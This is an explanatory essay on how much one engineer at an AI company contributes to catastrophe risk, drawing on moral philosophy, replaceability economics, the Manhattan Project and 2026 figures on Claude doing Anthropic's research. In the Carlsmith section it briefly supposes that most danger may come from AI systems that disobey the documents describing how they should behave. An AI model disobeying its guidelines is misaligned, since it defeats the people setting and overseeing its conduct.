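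The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong denied that driving a gas-guzzling car for fun on a Sunday afternoon does any harm. Hindriks reports in *The Problem of Insignificant Hands* that, on this view, nobody has a duty to give up such drives, because no one person emits enough greenhouse gas to cause harm on their own. Sinnott-Armstrong thought drivers should instead encourage their governments to ban these drives.

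But an act that couldn't cause a harm alone may still make the difference when others act too. One farmer can't empty an aquifer alone, but if it takes 501 farmers to empty it and exactly 500 of her neighbours are pumping, her pumping makes the difference. Sinnott-Armstrong's conclusion therefore also depends on the claim that the harm would happen at practically the same time without the drive.

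Nefsky's *Climate Change and Individual Obligations* describes an argument from Budolfson that a single drive has essentially no chance of making the climate worse. Even if the drive pushed emissions over a threshold that makes storms worse, other people's emissions would have crossed that threshold a tiny fraction of a second later.

Nefsky allows one exception, in which global emissions peak exactly at a threshold and then fall. No later emissions would cross that threshold, and every drive up to that point would have made a difference. She thinks this is very unlikely but possible, so she accepts that a single drive has a tiny chance of doing harm.

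Nefsky does not think that every tiny physical change carries a chance of harm. A drive might raise the sea by a trillionth of a metre without making any flood more harmful. If so, multiplying the harm to each person by the number of people living near the sea still gives zero. Kagan had argued that there must be a threshold somewhere whenever many acts together do harm, but Nefsky rejects his argument.

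An engineer who helps finish a dangerous system an hour sooner may change only the date of a catastrophe. She changes its probability if, say, a safety method or treaty that would have prevented it would have become ready during that hour. Her chance of making a difference depends on how likely that is, so she can't calculate it by dividing the catastrophe's probability by the number of engineers.

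Nefsky mainly objects that even a correct expected-value calculation gives implausible moral verdicts. She compares Ms. Lavish, who drives her SUV for fun most Sundays and heats an indoor pool, with Ms. Green, who lives in a tiny flat and occasionally drives to the woods to hike. One of Ms. Green's trips can produce as much carbon dioxide and as much pleasure as one of Ms. Lavish's. Someone who judges each trip by its expected value must then condemn both or permit both. Nefsky finds it implausible to condemn Ms. Green's occasional drive or to excuse the way Ms. Lavish lives.

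That objection concerns how much morality can demand of people, and doesn't show that the expected harm of either trip is zero. A person can accept that 8,000 expected deaths are a serious reason to resign and still ask how much anyone must give up to avoid causing them.

### Can expected value be trusted at one in a million?

In an expected value calculation, a one-in-a-million chance of 8 billion deaths is as bad as 8,000 certain deaths. Many people would disagree. Some would think the risk much worse, because extinction would also prevent all future generations, while others would think it less bad, because it will almost certainly kill nobody.

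An insurer can rely on expected values because it covers thousands of houses, and its average loss per house comes out close to the expected value. Humanity can go extinct only once, so the outcomes can't average out in this way. This weakens one practical argument for using expected value, but it doesn't show that the engineer should treat her chance of making a difference as zero.

Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, discusses proposals to ignore sufficiently improbable possibilities. Such a rule would help people who believe that some acts are absolutely forbidden, since almost anything they do has some tiny chance of being one of those acts. But it is difficult to decide which probabilities are small enough to ignore. If 1,000 engineers each ignored any chance below 1 in 100,000, each could ignore adding a risk of 1 in 1,000,000, even though together they would add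 a risk of 1 in 1,000. Parfit's reactor designers would make the same error.

A rule for ignoring improbable outcomes might not excuse the engineer in any case, because she gives the catastrophe a 30% chance. Only her chance of making a difference to it is small. She would need a rule for ignoring small changes in the probability of likely disasters, which is harder to defend.

Hindriks proposes that people have a duty to contribute only if the chance of success is high enough, and that a lower chance is enough when more is at stake. For example, people who have spent an hour searching a shopping mall for a child's lost teddy bear may stop, but they must keep looking if the child is the one lost, even if the chance of success is the same. On this view, a small chance of preventing human extinction would be hard to ignore, although he doesn't give a numerical cutoff.

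The case for ignoring tiny probabilities is stronger when someone can make the stakes as large as they like. A stranger might ask for $10 and promise to save ten quadrillion lives by magic. Even if the chance that he is telling the truth is one in a trillion, the expected benefit is 10,000 lives. If that doesn't persuade people, he can promise more. Most people would keep their money, and that seems right.

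The engineer's number differs in two ways. The world's population limits the deaths to 8 billion, unless she counts people who don't yet exist. And her chance is small because she is one of many contributors to a real project, not because the story is far-fetched. Still, nobody can measure an effect of one in a million, so her figure could be wrong by a factor of a thousand. If she thinks one in a million and one in a billion are equally likely to be right, the expected number of deaths is about 4,000, which is half what it would be without that doubt but still far from zero.

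### When the sign of the effect is unknown

A more serious problem is that she may not know whether she is making the catastrophe more or less likely. She might speed up a dangerous project, or catch an error that a less careful replacement would miss.

Suppose her staying changes the probability by one in a million, with a 60% chance of raising it and a 40% chance of lowering it. The expected harm is 60% of 8,000 deaths minus 40% of 8,000, or 1,600 deaths. If the chances were 50% each, the expected effect would be zero, even though staying would either raise or lower the expected number of deaths by 8,000.

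The chances of harm and benefit don't cancel merely because a person doesn't know which is more likely. Nefsky discusses this in connection with the "butterfly effect", in which a small disturbance of the air can change where a storm strikes. The philosopher John Broome used it to argue that changing the timing of emissions by a fraction of a second can make a difference. Nefsky replies that such a change is as likely to prevent a storm as to cause one, so the two chances cancel. Morgan-Knapp and Goodman, whom she cites, agree about a walk in the park but not about a drive, because a car's carbon dioxide adds heat to the atmosphere and so makes harm slightly more likely than benefit. The dispute is about whether there is any evidence that one outcome is more likely than the other, and even a slight difference is enough to matter when the stakes are large.

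Chappell warns against confusing doubt about whether an action helps or harms with having no influence. Someone who can't tell which candidate would govern better has a reason not to vote, but they would have the same reason if their vote were certain to decide the election. An engineer who says "it makes no difference whether I stay" may mean that she can't tell whether staying is good or bad.

If that is what she means, she has a strong reason to find out. With the 60–40 odds above, she should leave if she can learn nothing more and nothing else is at stake. If she could first learn whether her work helps or harms, she would stay only if it helps. There is a 40% chance that she would stay and save 8,000 expected lives, so the information is worth 3,200 expected lives.

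She may only be able to say that the chance of her work being harmful is between 40% and 60%. The expected effect of staying could then be anything from 1,600 lives saved to 1,600 lost. With a range that wide, she can't decide by expected value alone, and would have to narrow it or find another reason to choose.

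## Does it matter that someone else would do the job?

In a 1975 essay, Jonathan Glover discussed a scientist who could take a job in a chemical weapons laboratory. She thinks it would be better if nobody did such work, but that another scientist will take the job if she refuses. Unlike the hypothetical AI engineer, who believes her contribution is tiny, the weapons scientist could be the person who makes the weapon work and still say that her taking the job changes nothing.

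Glover accepted this reasoning when its premise is true. According to the Pomona College notes on his essay, he judged acts only by their consequences, so he thought an act that makes no difference isn't wrong. But he also thought that acts that seem to make no difference often have effects people overlook. For example, when a political party loses support, voters see less point in voting for it, and it loses still more. A vote that couldn't have won the election may help stop that decline. Glover also worried that people would use this reasoning to excuse terrible behaviour, and he discussed keeping it secret among the few who would apply it honestly.

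### When the replacement is certain

An expected value calculation can show that a small contribution matters, as it did for Kagan's shopper, who had a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 chickens. Venkatesh (2023), in *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice*, argues that it can't show this when someone else would make the contribution instead.

His example comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. George, a chemist, can have a job researching chemical weapons, and he knows that another scientist will take it if he doesn't. Suppose the research will lead to 1,000 deaths whoever does it:

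expected effect of taking the job = 1,000 deaths − 1,000 deaths = 0

The shopper's purchase might be the one that makes the butcher order more, but George can't make that kind of difference, because the laboratory needs one scientist and will have one either way. This is pre-emption, in which one act causes an outcome that another cause would otherwise have produced. George would do the research and help to cause 1,000 deaths, but he wouldn't increase the number of people who die.

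George's taking the job causes exactly zero expected deaths only if he is certain that someone else would take it and do equivalent work. If the chance of a replacement were 95%, his taking the job would cause 50 expected deaths. Venkatesh replies in a note that the other scientist might do more dangerous research, as in Williams's original story, and that George may need the salary more, so the effects could still cancel.

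Expected deaths could be the same whether or not George takes the job, but only by coincidence. Suppose his research would kill 1,000 people, and there is a 95% chance that another scientist would take the job if he declined. Expected deaths are then equal only if the other scientist's research would kill about 1,053 people. If it would kill 1,100, George saves 45 expected lives by taking the job. He should therefore expect to make some difference, though it may be very small and he may not know whether it is good or bad.

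Pre-emption can also be partial. Some governments limit carbon emissions by issuing a fixed number of permits, which companies can trade. If a household uses less energy, its suppliers need fewer permits, and other companies can buy the spare ones and emit the carbon instead. Not all emissions require permits, so Venkatesh concludes that someone who cuts their emissions by a tonne probably still cuts the world's, but by less than a tonne. Some environmentalists buy permits and never use them, which stops anyone else from emitting the carbon they allow.

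### Replaceability and careers

In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2013) applies this kind of subtraction to choosing a career. He imagines a graduate, Sophie, who could work for a charity and save ten lives a week. If she turned the job down, a slightly less efficient person would take it and save nine, so Sophie's work would save only one extra life a week. She would make a much larger difference by taking a highly paid job and giving away two-thirds of her salary, because the person who would otherwise have had that job would probably have donated very little.

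MacAskill then considered jobs that do harm. Suppose Sophie becomes an engineer at a petrochemical company, which contributes to climate change. Another engineer would have taken the job and caused at least as much pollution, so MacAskill argued that her taking it makes nobody worse off and benefits the people who receive her donations.

One objection is that people shouldn't harm some to help others, just as a surgeon must not kill one patient and use the organs to save five. MacAskill replied that the surgeon's victim would otherwise have lived, whereas the victims of climate change would suffer the same harm if Sophie refused the job. He compared her to Jim, another of Williams's characters, who can save 19 people by killing one who would die anyway. Even Williams thought Jim should probably kill that person.

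The reply works less well for a financial trader whose speculation on wheat hurts poor people. A different trader would have made different trades, so by taking the job she harms some people who would otherwise have been unharmed. MacAskill thought the job could still be justified if she does less harm than her replacement would have, or if her donations do far more good. His reason was that she doesn't intend the harm. He did not extend the argument to hit men or concentration camp guards.

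Another objection concerns integrity. Williams thought George had a strong reason to refuse because weapons research would violate his deepest commitments. MacAskill granted this about George, but pointed out that many graduates have no such commitment, or have one that rests on a mistake. Someone who hates oil companies because she cares about the climate might do more for the climate by working for one and funding climate projects. Friedrich Engels worked a job he hated at a capitalist company to pay for Karl Marx's research, and MacAskill thought this showed more integrity than refusing would have.

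MacAskill also used the example of Oskar Schindler, who ran factories for the Nazis and spent the profits on saving 1,200 Jews. But Schindler reduced his factories' output by deliberately running them less efficiently than another manager would have. An engineer who works as hard as her replacement would doesn't reduce output in this way. She may also become more like that replacement over time. MacAskill accepted that colleagues can corrupt a person's ideals, and he suggested that people publicly declare their intentions so that it would be embarrassing to abandon them.

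In 2015, 80,000 Hours, the careers charity that MacAskill co-founded, apologised in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* for having sometimes presented replaceability too simply. It had suggested that a person's direct effect in a job is typically close to zero, and had used this to partly defend harmful work. It now said that replaceability shows only that the effect is smaller than it looks, not how much smaller, and that "50% of a lot of harm is still a lot of harm". It added that most moral theories other than consequentialism forbid harming someone even if they will suffer the harm anyway. They forbid shooting somebody, for example, even if a hit man is about to do it.

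### What happens to everyone else

When people say "someone else will do it", they usually think only about the job. But two people are involved, and both will be doing something whichever of them gets it. If an engineer stays, the person who would have replaced her works elsewhere. If she leaves, that person does her job and she works elsewhere. The difference between the two cases is:

effect of staying = her work in the job − the replacement's work in the job + the replacement's work elsewhere − her work elsewhere

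Here each person's work is measured by how much it raises the probability of catastrophe, with a negative amount if it lowers the probability. Adding these amounts is accurate enough when they are all small.

Suppose an engineer's work raises the probability of a catastrophe by 10 in a million over a year. If she leaves, her company needs three months to find a replacement, who gets 80% as much done. In the remaining nine months, the replacement adds 6 in a million (three-quarters of 80% of 10). The replacement would otherwise have spent those nine months on safety research and lowered the probability by 1 in a million. After leaving, the engineer would do safety research herself and lower the probability by 2 in a million.

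| Change in the probability, per million | If she stays | If she leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Work in the job | +10 | +6 |
| The replacement's work elsewhere | −1 | 0 |
| Her work elsewhere | 0 | −2 |
| Total | +9 | +4 |

By staying she raises the probability by 5 in a million, half of what her work seems to add.

The result depends on who would replace her. If the replacement were careless and added 14 in a million instead of 6, the total would be 12 if she left and 9 if she stayed, so staying would make the catastrophe less likely. If the replacement came from another AI company, where they would have added 6 in a million, the total would be 16 if she stayed and 4 if she left. Staying would then raise the probability by 12 in a million, more than her own work does, because leaving would also take someone out of another dangerous job.

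People who say they are replaceable often assume that the replacement would do the same work, and overlook what each of them would do if the other took the job. 80,000 Hours pointed out that the successful applicant is often much better than the next-best one, and that an employer may not find anybody else at the same salary. It recommended that applicants ask the employer what it would do if it couldn't hire them.

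### A quarter of a worker

The replacement's old employer will look for someone new too, and so will that person's old employer. Nobody can follow the whole chain, but economists can estimate its overall effect on employment from supply and demand. 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* (2014) does this for a person joining an occupation, and the same reasoning works in reverse for a person leaving one.

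Answering this question requires two numbers. The elasticity of supply, e_s, is the percentage by which the number of people willing to do the work rises when wages rise by 1%. The elasticity of demand, e_d, is the percentage by which the number of workers that employers want falls when wages rise by 1%.

Suppose 1,000 engineers work in an industry, e_s is 1.5 and e_d is 0.5. One engineer leaves for good. Employers are now short of 0.1% of their workers, so they offer higher wages. Each 1% rise closes the gap by 2%, because it attracts 1.5% more engineers and makes employers want 0.5% fewer. Wages therefore need to rise by 0.05% to close a gap of 0.1%. At that wage, new engineers make up for 0.75 of the one who left, and employers do without the other 0.25. In general:

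fall in employment when one worker leaves = e_d ÷ (e_d + e_s) = 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 1.5) = 0.25

The loss of a quarter of an engineer is an average, which could mean that each departure has a 1 in 4 chance of leaving the industry with one engineer fewer. If 100 engineers left, the industry would have about 25 fewer.

| Elasticity of demand | Elasticity of supply | Fall in employment when one worker leaves |
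|---|---|---|
| 0 (a fixed number of jobs) | 1.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0 (nobody else will do it) | 1 |

80,000 Hours thought that one more person entering a field would add close to zero jobs where regulators limit the number of places and there are plenty of qualified applicants, as in the training of British barristers. It expected the person to add less than half a job in banking, since people with those skills can easily move between industries, and more than half a job in charities, because people who badly want to work there won't leave when wages fall slightly. It put the figure close to one for highly specialised employers that struggle to fill their posts, such as the charity evaluator GiveWell, and thought the supply and demand model no longer applied to them.

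Economists rarely know how strongly labor supply and demand respond to wages (their elasticities) for a particular job. One estimate put the elasticity of the supply of nurses to a single hospital between 1.3 and 3.8, but a later study put it at 0.1. If hospitals' elasticity of demand were 0.5, a nurse's departure would reduce employment by about 0.12 of a nurse with a supply elasticity of 3.8, and by about 0.83 with one of 0.1.

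The formula also assumes that all workers are equally good, so it can't be used to predict whether the new engineers will be more careful than the one they replace. And the answer depends on which market a person leaves. An engineer who resigns from one AI company to join another doesn't reduce the number of engineers in the industry.

Partial replacement weakens MacAskill's defence of the petrochemical job. If Sophie adds a quarter of an engineer to the industry by joining it, she is responsible for about a quarter of an engineer's pollution. Her donations may do more good than that pollution does harm, but she can no longer say that she makes nobody worse off.

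### Carlsmith's decision to join Anthropic

Joe Carlsmith, who joined Anthropic despite his double-digit estimate of the risk, had to make this kind of judgement in 2025 without being able to measure any of the terms. The only justification he saw for trying to build superintelligence was that someone else may build it otherwise. That depends on whether others would replace a company, which is a separate question from whether anyone would replace Carlsmith himself.

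In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Joe Carlsmith imagined the AI industry with and without Anthropic, and felt worse about the industry without it. He warned in a footnote that anyone making this comparison must also imagine what Anthropic's staff would otherwise be doing. Some of its safety researchers might be working for governments or non-profits if the company didn't exist, and one argument against Anthropic is that it concentrates such people in one place.

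He hoped that Anthropic would, among other things, demonstrate alarming behaviour in its own models and support regulation. But he was wary of relying on the company to do these things if they would seriously harm its business.

For his own role, he started from the presumption that a person who joins a harmful organisation will strengthen whatever it already does, unless their particular work outweighs this. His job would be to help write the document that describes how Claude should behave, and he believed that his background made him especially suited to it, so a replacement might do it less well. He also admitted that the work might matter little, because most of the danger may come from AI systems that disobey such documents, however good the documents are. (He raised, too, the possibility that his choice is linked to the choices of others who reason like him, but did not try to settle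 it.)

One reader commented that the post read as "a full justification for not working at Anthropic", although Carlsmith reached the opposite conclusion. The same reader said Carlsmith had ignored an obvious alternative, which was to work against the company as a lobbyist or diplomat and campaign for an international treaty to restrain all the developers. Another reader replied that Carlsmith disagreed about which arguments were stronger.

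Carlsmith did acknowledge that work on restraining AI development is extremely important, but he wrote that people also need to learn how to make AI systems safe, and that employees of AI companies can help bring about restraint too. The critic's point is stronger as an objection to what he left out. Carlsmith said that much of his uncertainty was about whether he could do more valuable work elsewhere, but chose not to explain his thinking on that. Readers therefore can't check one of the most important parts of his calculation, although another commenter noted that outsiders rarely have the information to judge such a decision.

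### The atomic scientists

The scientists who worked towards the first atomic bomb also thought others might build it. Leo Szilard, a physicist who had fled Germany when Hitler came to power, thought of a nuclear chain reaction years before anyone knew how to produce one. When scientists announced the discovery of nuclear fission in early 1939, he asked physicists in several countries not to publish anything that would help Germany make a bomb.

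American, British and Danish physicists agreed to keep quiet about chain reactions, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie, in France, did not agree and published measurements showing that a splitting uranium atom releases several neutrons, which could split further atoms. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises a study by Katja Grace for the AI safety institute, says that his paper caused several world powers to start nuclear weapons programmes.

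Keeping the secret was a weakest-link problem, because any one physicist could give it away. Joliot-Curie's decision therefore had a large effect, though perhaps only on the timing. Szilard had also detected the extra neutrons, and other laboratories could have repeated the experiment. MIRI concludes that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation, but may not have made much difference because the project fell far behind for other reasons.

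Szilard is better known for the letter that he and Albert Einstein sent to President Roosevelt in August 1939. Physics World's *Leo Szilard* gives the usual account, that the letter eventually led to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb. But in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, the historian told Grace in 2014 that the bomb's timeline would hardly have changed without the letter. The letter led to a small committee that paid for experiments, and Wellerstein suspected that another part of the government would soon have set up something similar.

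In Wellerstein's account, the turning point came in 1941, when British scientists concluded that the United States could build a bomb without great difficulty. The chairman of the American committee did not pass on their report. A British emissary eventually persuaded Vannevar Bush, a senior scientific administrator, who took control of the research and pushed it into production by late 1942. Wellerstein thinks Bush was probably the most important person in getting the project started, because nobody else had both the power and the will to do it. On this view, someone else would soon have done what Szilard did with his letter, but Bush would have been very hard to replace.

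Wellerstein acknowledged that his claim about the letter was speculative. Ord (2022) cautions that developing such a technology depends a good deal on chance, so it might not turn out the same way twice.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist working in Liverpool, realised in 1939 that an atomic bomb might be possible. The Independent quotes him as saying that he feared someone would put the idea into practice, but "the thought that I would do it did not occur". He later persuaded himself to work on it, reasoning that the Allies could stop Germany from using a bomb only if they had one too and threatened to retaliate (Miller 2005, *leaving manhatten project*).

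Rotblat's reasoning differed from George's. Another chemist would make the same weapon if George refused, whereas any German bomb would have been a separate weapon in enemy hands. Rotblat thought an Allied bomb would make Germany less likely to use its bomb, so his case for helping depended on whether Germany was really building one.

According to *Are you really in a race?*, an essay that draws lessons for AI, Germany decided in 1942 against a programme like the Manhattan Project, so the Allies sped up a dangerous technology to win a race that no one else was running. They had reason to fear a German bomb in 1939, but the belief that someone else will build a weapon can become false without the people building it noticing.

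Rotblat says in *Rotblat Account* that he asked to leave after learning towards the end of 1944 that Germany had abandoned its bomb project. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Many of his colleagues had also joined because of Germany, and he later listed their reasons for staying. The most common was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some hoped it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. He thought most scientists on the project were content to let other people decide how to use their work. He does not mention anyone who stayed because someone else would have done the job.

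Nothing in his account suggests that his departure delayed the bomb, which was ready by July 1945. He also could not easily persuade others to follow him, because the head of intelligence at Los Alamos, the laboratory where he worked, insisted that he tell nobody why he was leaving. He said instead that he was leaving out of concern for his wife in Poland.

He also couldn't take back the work he had already done. In *No Consolation For Kalashnikov*, Forge points out that weapons researchers produce designs, which other people can use long after the original threat has gone. Forge therefore thinks it is wrong for them to knowingly provide the means for unjustified harm, even if someone else would have produced the same design. Forge would allow weapons research only when an attack is an immediate threat.

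Rotblat's later work probably made more difference than his departure from Los Alamos. He moved into medical physics, helped to organise a travelling exhibition that explained nuclear energy to the British public, and worked with Bertrand Russell on what became the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from the Manhattan Project and elsewhere met to discuss the danger of nuclear weapons. If he had stayed until the bomb was finished, he could still have done all this afterwards, as some of his colleagues did. So this work counts as an effect of his leaving only to the extent that he wouldn't have done it otherwise.

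## How large is one AI engineer's effect?

As far as anyone can tell, Rotblat's departure from Los Alamos didn't delay the atomic bomb. An engineer who leaves an AI company may never learn what difference leaving made, but she can estimate it beforehand. The estimate needs five numbers, all of which are assumptions because nobody has measured any of them well.

Assume that 5,000 people around the world do work comparable to hers. One more person makes that workforce 0.02% larger.

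Progress speeds up by less than the workforce grows, because researchers also need computers for their experiments and sometimes duplicate each other's work. Assume that the speed of progress is proportional to the number of people raised to the power 0.4. Doubling the workforce would then make progress only 32% faster. For a change as small as one person, the exponent simply multiplies the percentage:

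speed-up from one person = 0.4 × 0.02% = 0.008%

If the workforce needs three years to build a system capable of causing the catastrophe and she works on it throughout, a speed-up of 0.008% means the system arrives about two hours sooner.

People could have used those two hours to prepare, for example by testing safety methods or negotiating a treaty. If losing a whole year of preparation would raise P(C) by 2 percentage points, say from 30% to 32%, then losing two hours, about 1/4,200 of a year, would raise it by about 5 in a million.

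Finally, assume that other engineers would make up for three-quarters of her work if she left, as in the supply and demand example. Her marginal effect is the remaining quarter:

marginal effect = (0.4 ÷ 5,000) × 3 years × 2% per year × 0.25 = 1.2 in a million

So the hypothetical engineer's one in a million is a reasonable guess, but much larger and smaller numbers are reasonable too.

### Which assumption matters most

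The five inputs multiply, so doubling any one of them either doubles the answer or, as with the workforce, halves it. The most important input is therefore the one that could be furthest from the truth. The ranges in this table are also assumptions, and each row changes only one input.

| Input | Central value | Range | Marginal effect, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent on labour | 0.4 | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.6 to 2.4 |
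| People doing comparable work | 5,000 | 20,000 to 1,000 | 0.3 to 6 |
| Years until the dangerous system | 3 | 1 to 10 | 0.4 to 4 |
| Risk added by losing a year of preparation | 2 points | 0.1 to 10 points | 0.06 to 6 |
| Share of her work that nobody replaces | 25% | 5% to 100% | 0.24 to 4.8 |

The value of a year of preparation matters most to the estimate, because it could plausibly vary by a factor of 100. An engineer could learn a good deal about how replaceable she is by asking her manager how hiring is going, but nobody can tell her how much safer another year of preparation would make the world.

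That input could be negative. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (80,000 Hours, 2023) describes a possible "hardware overhang". If researchers slow down while manufacturers keep making computer chips, progress could be faster once research catches up. People would then have less time to study systems that resemble the dangerous ones but are still safe to experiment on. If an earlier arrival made the catastrophe less likely for this reason, the engineer's two hours would lower the risk.

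Her effect would be 1 in 2 billion if all five inputs were at the low end of their ranges, and 1 in 1,250 if all were at the high end. But her estimates are unlikely to all be too high or all too low. If she is 90% sure of each range, and her errors are independent and follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale (where each step multiplies a number by ten), she can be 90% sure that her effect is between about 1 in 50 million and 1 in 50,000.

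The middle of that range is about 0.6 in a million, but the average is about 5 in a million because a few very high values pull it up. An expected value calculation uses the average, so an engineer who multiplies the most likely value of each input may get an expected harm that is several times too low.

### Estimates for capability work and safety work

Capability work makes AI systems more powerful, while safety work makes them less dangerous. Published estimates of one capability researcher's effect are rare and usually stop after the first step. 80,000 Hours quotes an anonymous adviser who noted that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a large AI conference, in 2021. One more researcher would increase that number by 1/6,000, or 0.017%. The adviser thought the harm from adding one researcher was probably smaller than the good that a safety-minded person could do later with the skills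 and contacts they gained, partly because the adviser believed that speeding up AI at that stage reduced safety only slightly.

The adviser's 0.017%, or 1/6,000, is close to the 0.02% in the worked estimate, but it is a share of the workforce, not a change in the probability of catastrophe. Reading it as a risk would exaggerate the effect more than a hundredfold. The adviser also said that the argument doesn't apply to a whole company, and 80,000 Hours is wary of it because people can use it to justify unethical actions.

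Some people measure the effect of safety work in microdooms. One microdoom is a one-in-a-million probability of an existential catastrophe, so the engineer adds about one. An early set of estimates of how many microdooms one more safety worker would prevent came from three deliberately simple models, which assumed a safety workforce of 350.

One model assumed that 100,000 safety workers would lower the probability of catastrophe by 20 percentage points, and that each new worker would help less than the one before. If the benefit grows with the logarithm of the workforce, the 351st worker contributes:

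20% × ln(351 ÷ 350) ÷ ln(100,000) = about 49 in a million

The same formula gives about 5 in a million for a new worker once the field has 3,500 people. Another model is based on the assumption that growing the field from 350 to 10,000 people would lower the risk by 10 percentage points, with each added person contributing equally. Each would then lower the risk by about 10 in a million, or 10 microdooms.

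The remaining model assumed that the 350 existing workers were already lowering the risk by 10 percentage points, and that a tenth of them accounted for 90% of that reduction. The average worker then prevented 286 microdooms, but the median worker prevented only about 31. Even someone who outperformed 90% of the field prevented fewer than the average.

The estimated good done by a safety worker is far larger than the estimated harm done by a capability engineer. But all three models assume a total benefit of 10 or 20 points and divide it among the workers, so they can't provide evidence that safety work helps. Their results are also large because the field was small, and they leave out replacement. If others would have done three-quarters of the new worker's research anyway, the estimate of 49 microdooms falls to about 12.

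### Does the average mislead?

The same skew may exist among engineers. If 500 of the 5,000 do 90% of the work, those 500 each have about nine times the average engineer's effect, or about 11 in a million. The other 4,500 each have about 0.13 in a million. 80,000 Hours told readers in 2023 that people at the start of their careers probably wouldn't have much impact, "whether for good or for bad".

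Some people argue that a few individuals made the main breakthroughs in AI, often by pursuing ideas that were unpopular until they worked. Their usual example is Alec Radford, the lead author of OpenAI's 2018 paper on GPT, the first of the models that led to ChatGPT. They doubt that anybody would have replaced Radford within a month if he had worked on something else.

Other researchers were close to the same approach. In January 2018, five months before OpenAI published GPT, Jeremy Howard and Sebastian Ruder published a method for training a language model on general text and then adapting it to particular tasks. In October 2018, Google published BERT, which combined a similar idea with the type of neural network that GPT used. Google's researchers knew about GPT, so BERT wasn't an independent discovery, but the general approach would probably have appeared without Radford. It is less clear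 that another company would have kept making such models larger as early as OpenAI did.

Discoveries in other fields often have more than one discoverer. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, including calculus and natural selection. Their list weakens the claim that progress depends on irreplaceable geniuses, but it doesn't show how many discoveries only one person could have made. Independent discoveries can also be years apart, as with calculus, which Newton worked out about ten years before Leibniz.

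An exceptional researcher could have a much larger effect than an ordinary engineer, even if someone else would have had the same idea a month later. If the idea brings the dangerous system forward by that month, then at 2 percentage points per year it raises the probability of catastrophe by about 1,700 in a million, or 1 in 600. That is roughly 1,400 times the ordinary engineer's effect.

An engineer who doesn't know whether she will have such an idea should include the chance that she will in her estimate. If one in 5,000 people has one, that chance adds 0.3 in a million to her expected effect, about a quarter of what her routine work adds.

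To study how losing a leading scientist affects a field, economists have used unexpected deaths, which, unlike resignations, don't happen in response to how the field is going. In 2010 Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang reported that after the sudden or early deaths of 112 eminent life scientists, their co-authors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8% and did not recover. The scientists had therefore contributed something their colleagues couldn't easily replace.

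In 2019 Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin studied whole fields after the early deaths of 452 such scientists. Former collaborators published less in those fields, but outsiders published more, and other scientists were unusually likely to cite the outsiders' papers. The outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a leader who was still alive. An exceptional person's departure can therefore change a field's direction without slowing it down. An AI company differs from academic biology, however, and its rivals can compete with it while its leading engineers are still there.

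Exceptional people can also speed up others' work without making a discovery themselves. One machine learning expert who gave up capability work about a decade ago has wondered whether just asking good questions at lunch at OpenAI would have made the company 2% faster. If OpenAI accounted for a fifth of the world's progress, that would have sped up global progress by 0.4%, which is 50 times the 0.008% in the worked estimate. The expert didn't claim to know the real figure, and probably no one could.

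In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's 2026 report on its own research, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark argue that "eureka" moments are rare in AI. Ideas as important as the Transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers mostly make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again. If that is right, most progress comes from routine work of the sort the average covers, and AI now does much of it.

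### When AI does much of the research

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on this. In January, a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that AI wrote 70% to 90% of the company's code. Anthropic later reported that, as of May, Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because more code isn't necessarily better.

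Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development by August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude led a task if it completed most of it from a brief instruction while a person supervised. It did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured. About 30,000 AI agents (copies of a model that carry out tasks on their own) were doing research and engineering at any given time on the company's most-used internal platform.

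Anthropic produced all of these figures about itself. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic calculated the 26% from internal records such as Slack messages, which outsiders can't see. The figures also measure who does the work, which doesn't directly show how much faster it gets done. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that the fraction of work done by AI is a nearly useless measure because AI changes what work a company does. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one type of error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years, so the work probably wouldn't have happened without Claude.

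The evidence on speed is weaker. Half of 130 Anthropic research staff estimated in March that they produced at least four times as much with the company's best model as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an outside assessment by a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, cites METR's own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. In August, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). According to the website Globaia, METR estimated in a report of 5 November that the pace of progress at the company had about doubled, and cautioned that the public had to rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal.

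If AI doubles the research speed of all 5,000 people, one engineer still contributes one part in 5,000. The dangerous system arrives in a year and a half instead of three years, so her 0.008% amounts to one hour instead of two. Her effect would be half as large, unless each lost hour now matters twice as much because people have less time to prepare.

Her effect would shrink further if AI could do her job without her. If the 26% of work that Claude leads needed no people, and the exponent on human labour fell in proportion, from 0.4 to 0.3, her effect would fall from 1.2 to 0.9 in a million. If AI also made her easier to replace, so that the company lost 10% of her work instead of 25% when she left, her effect would fall to about 0.4 in a million.

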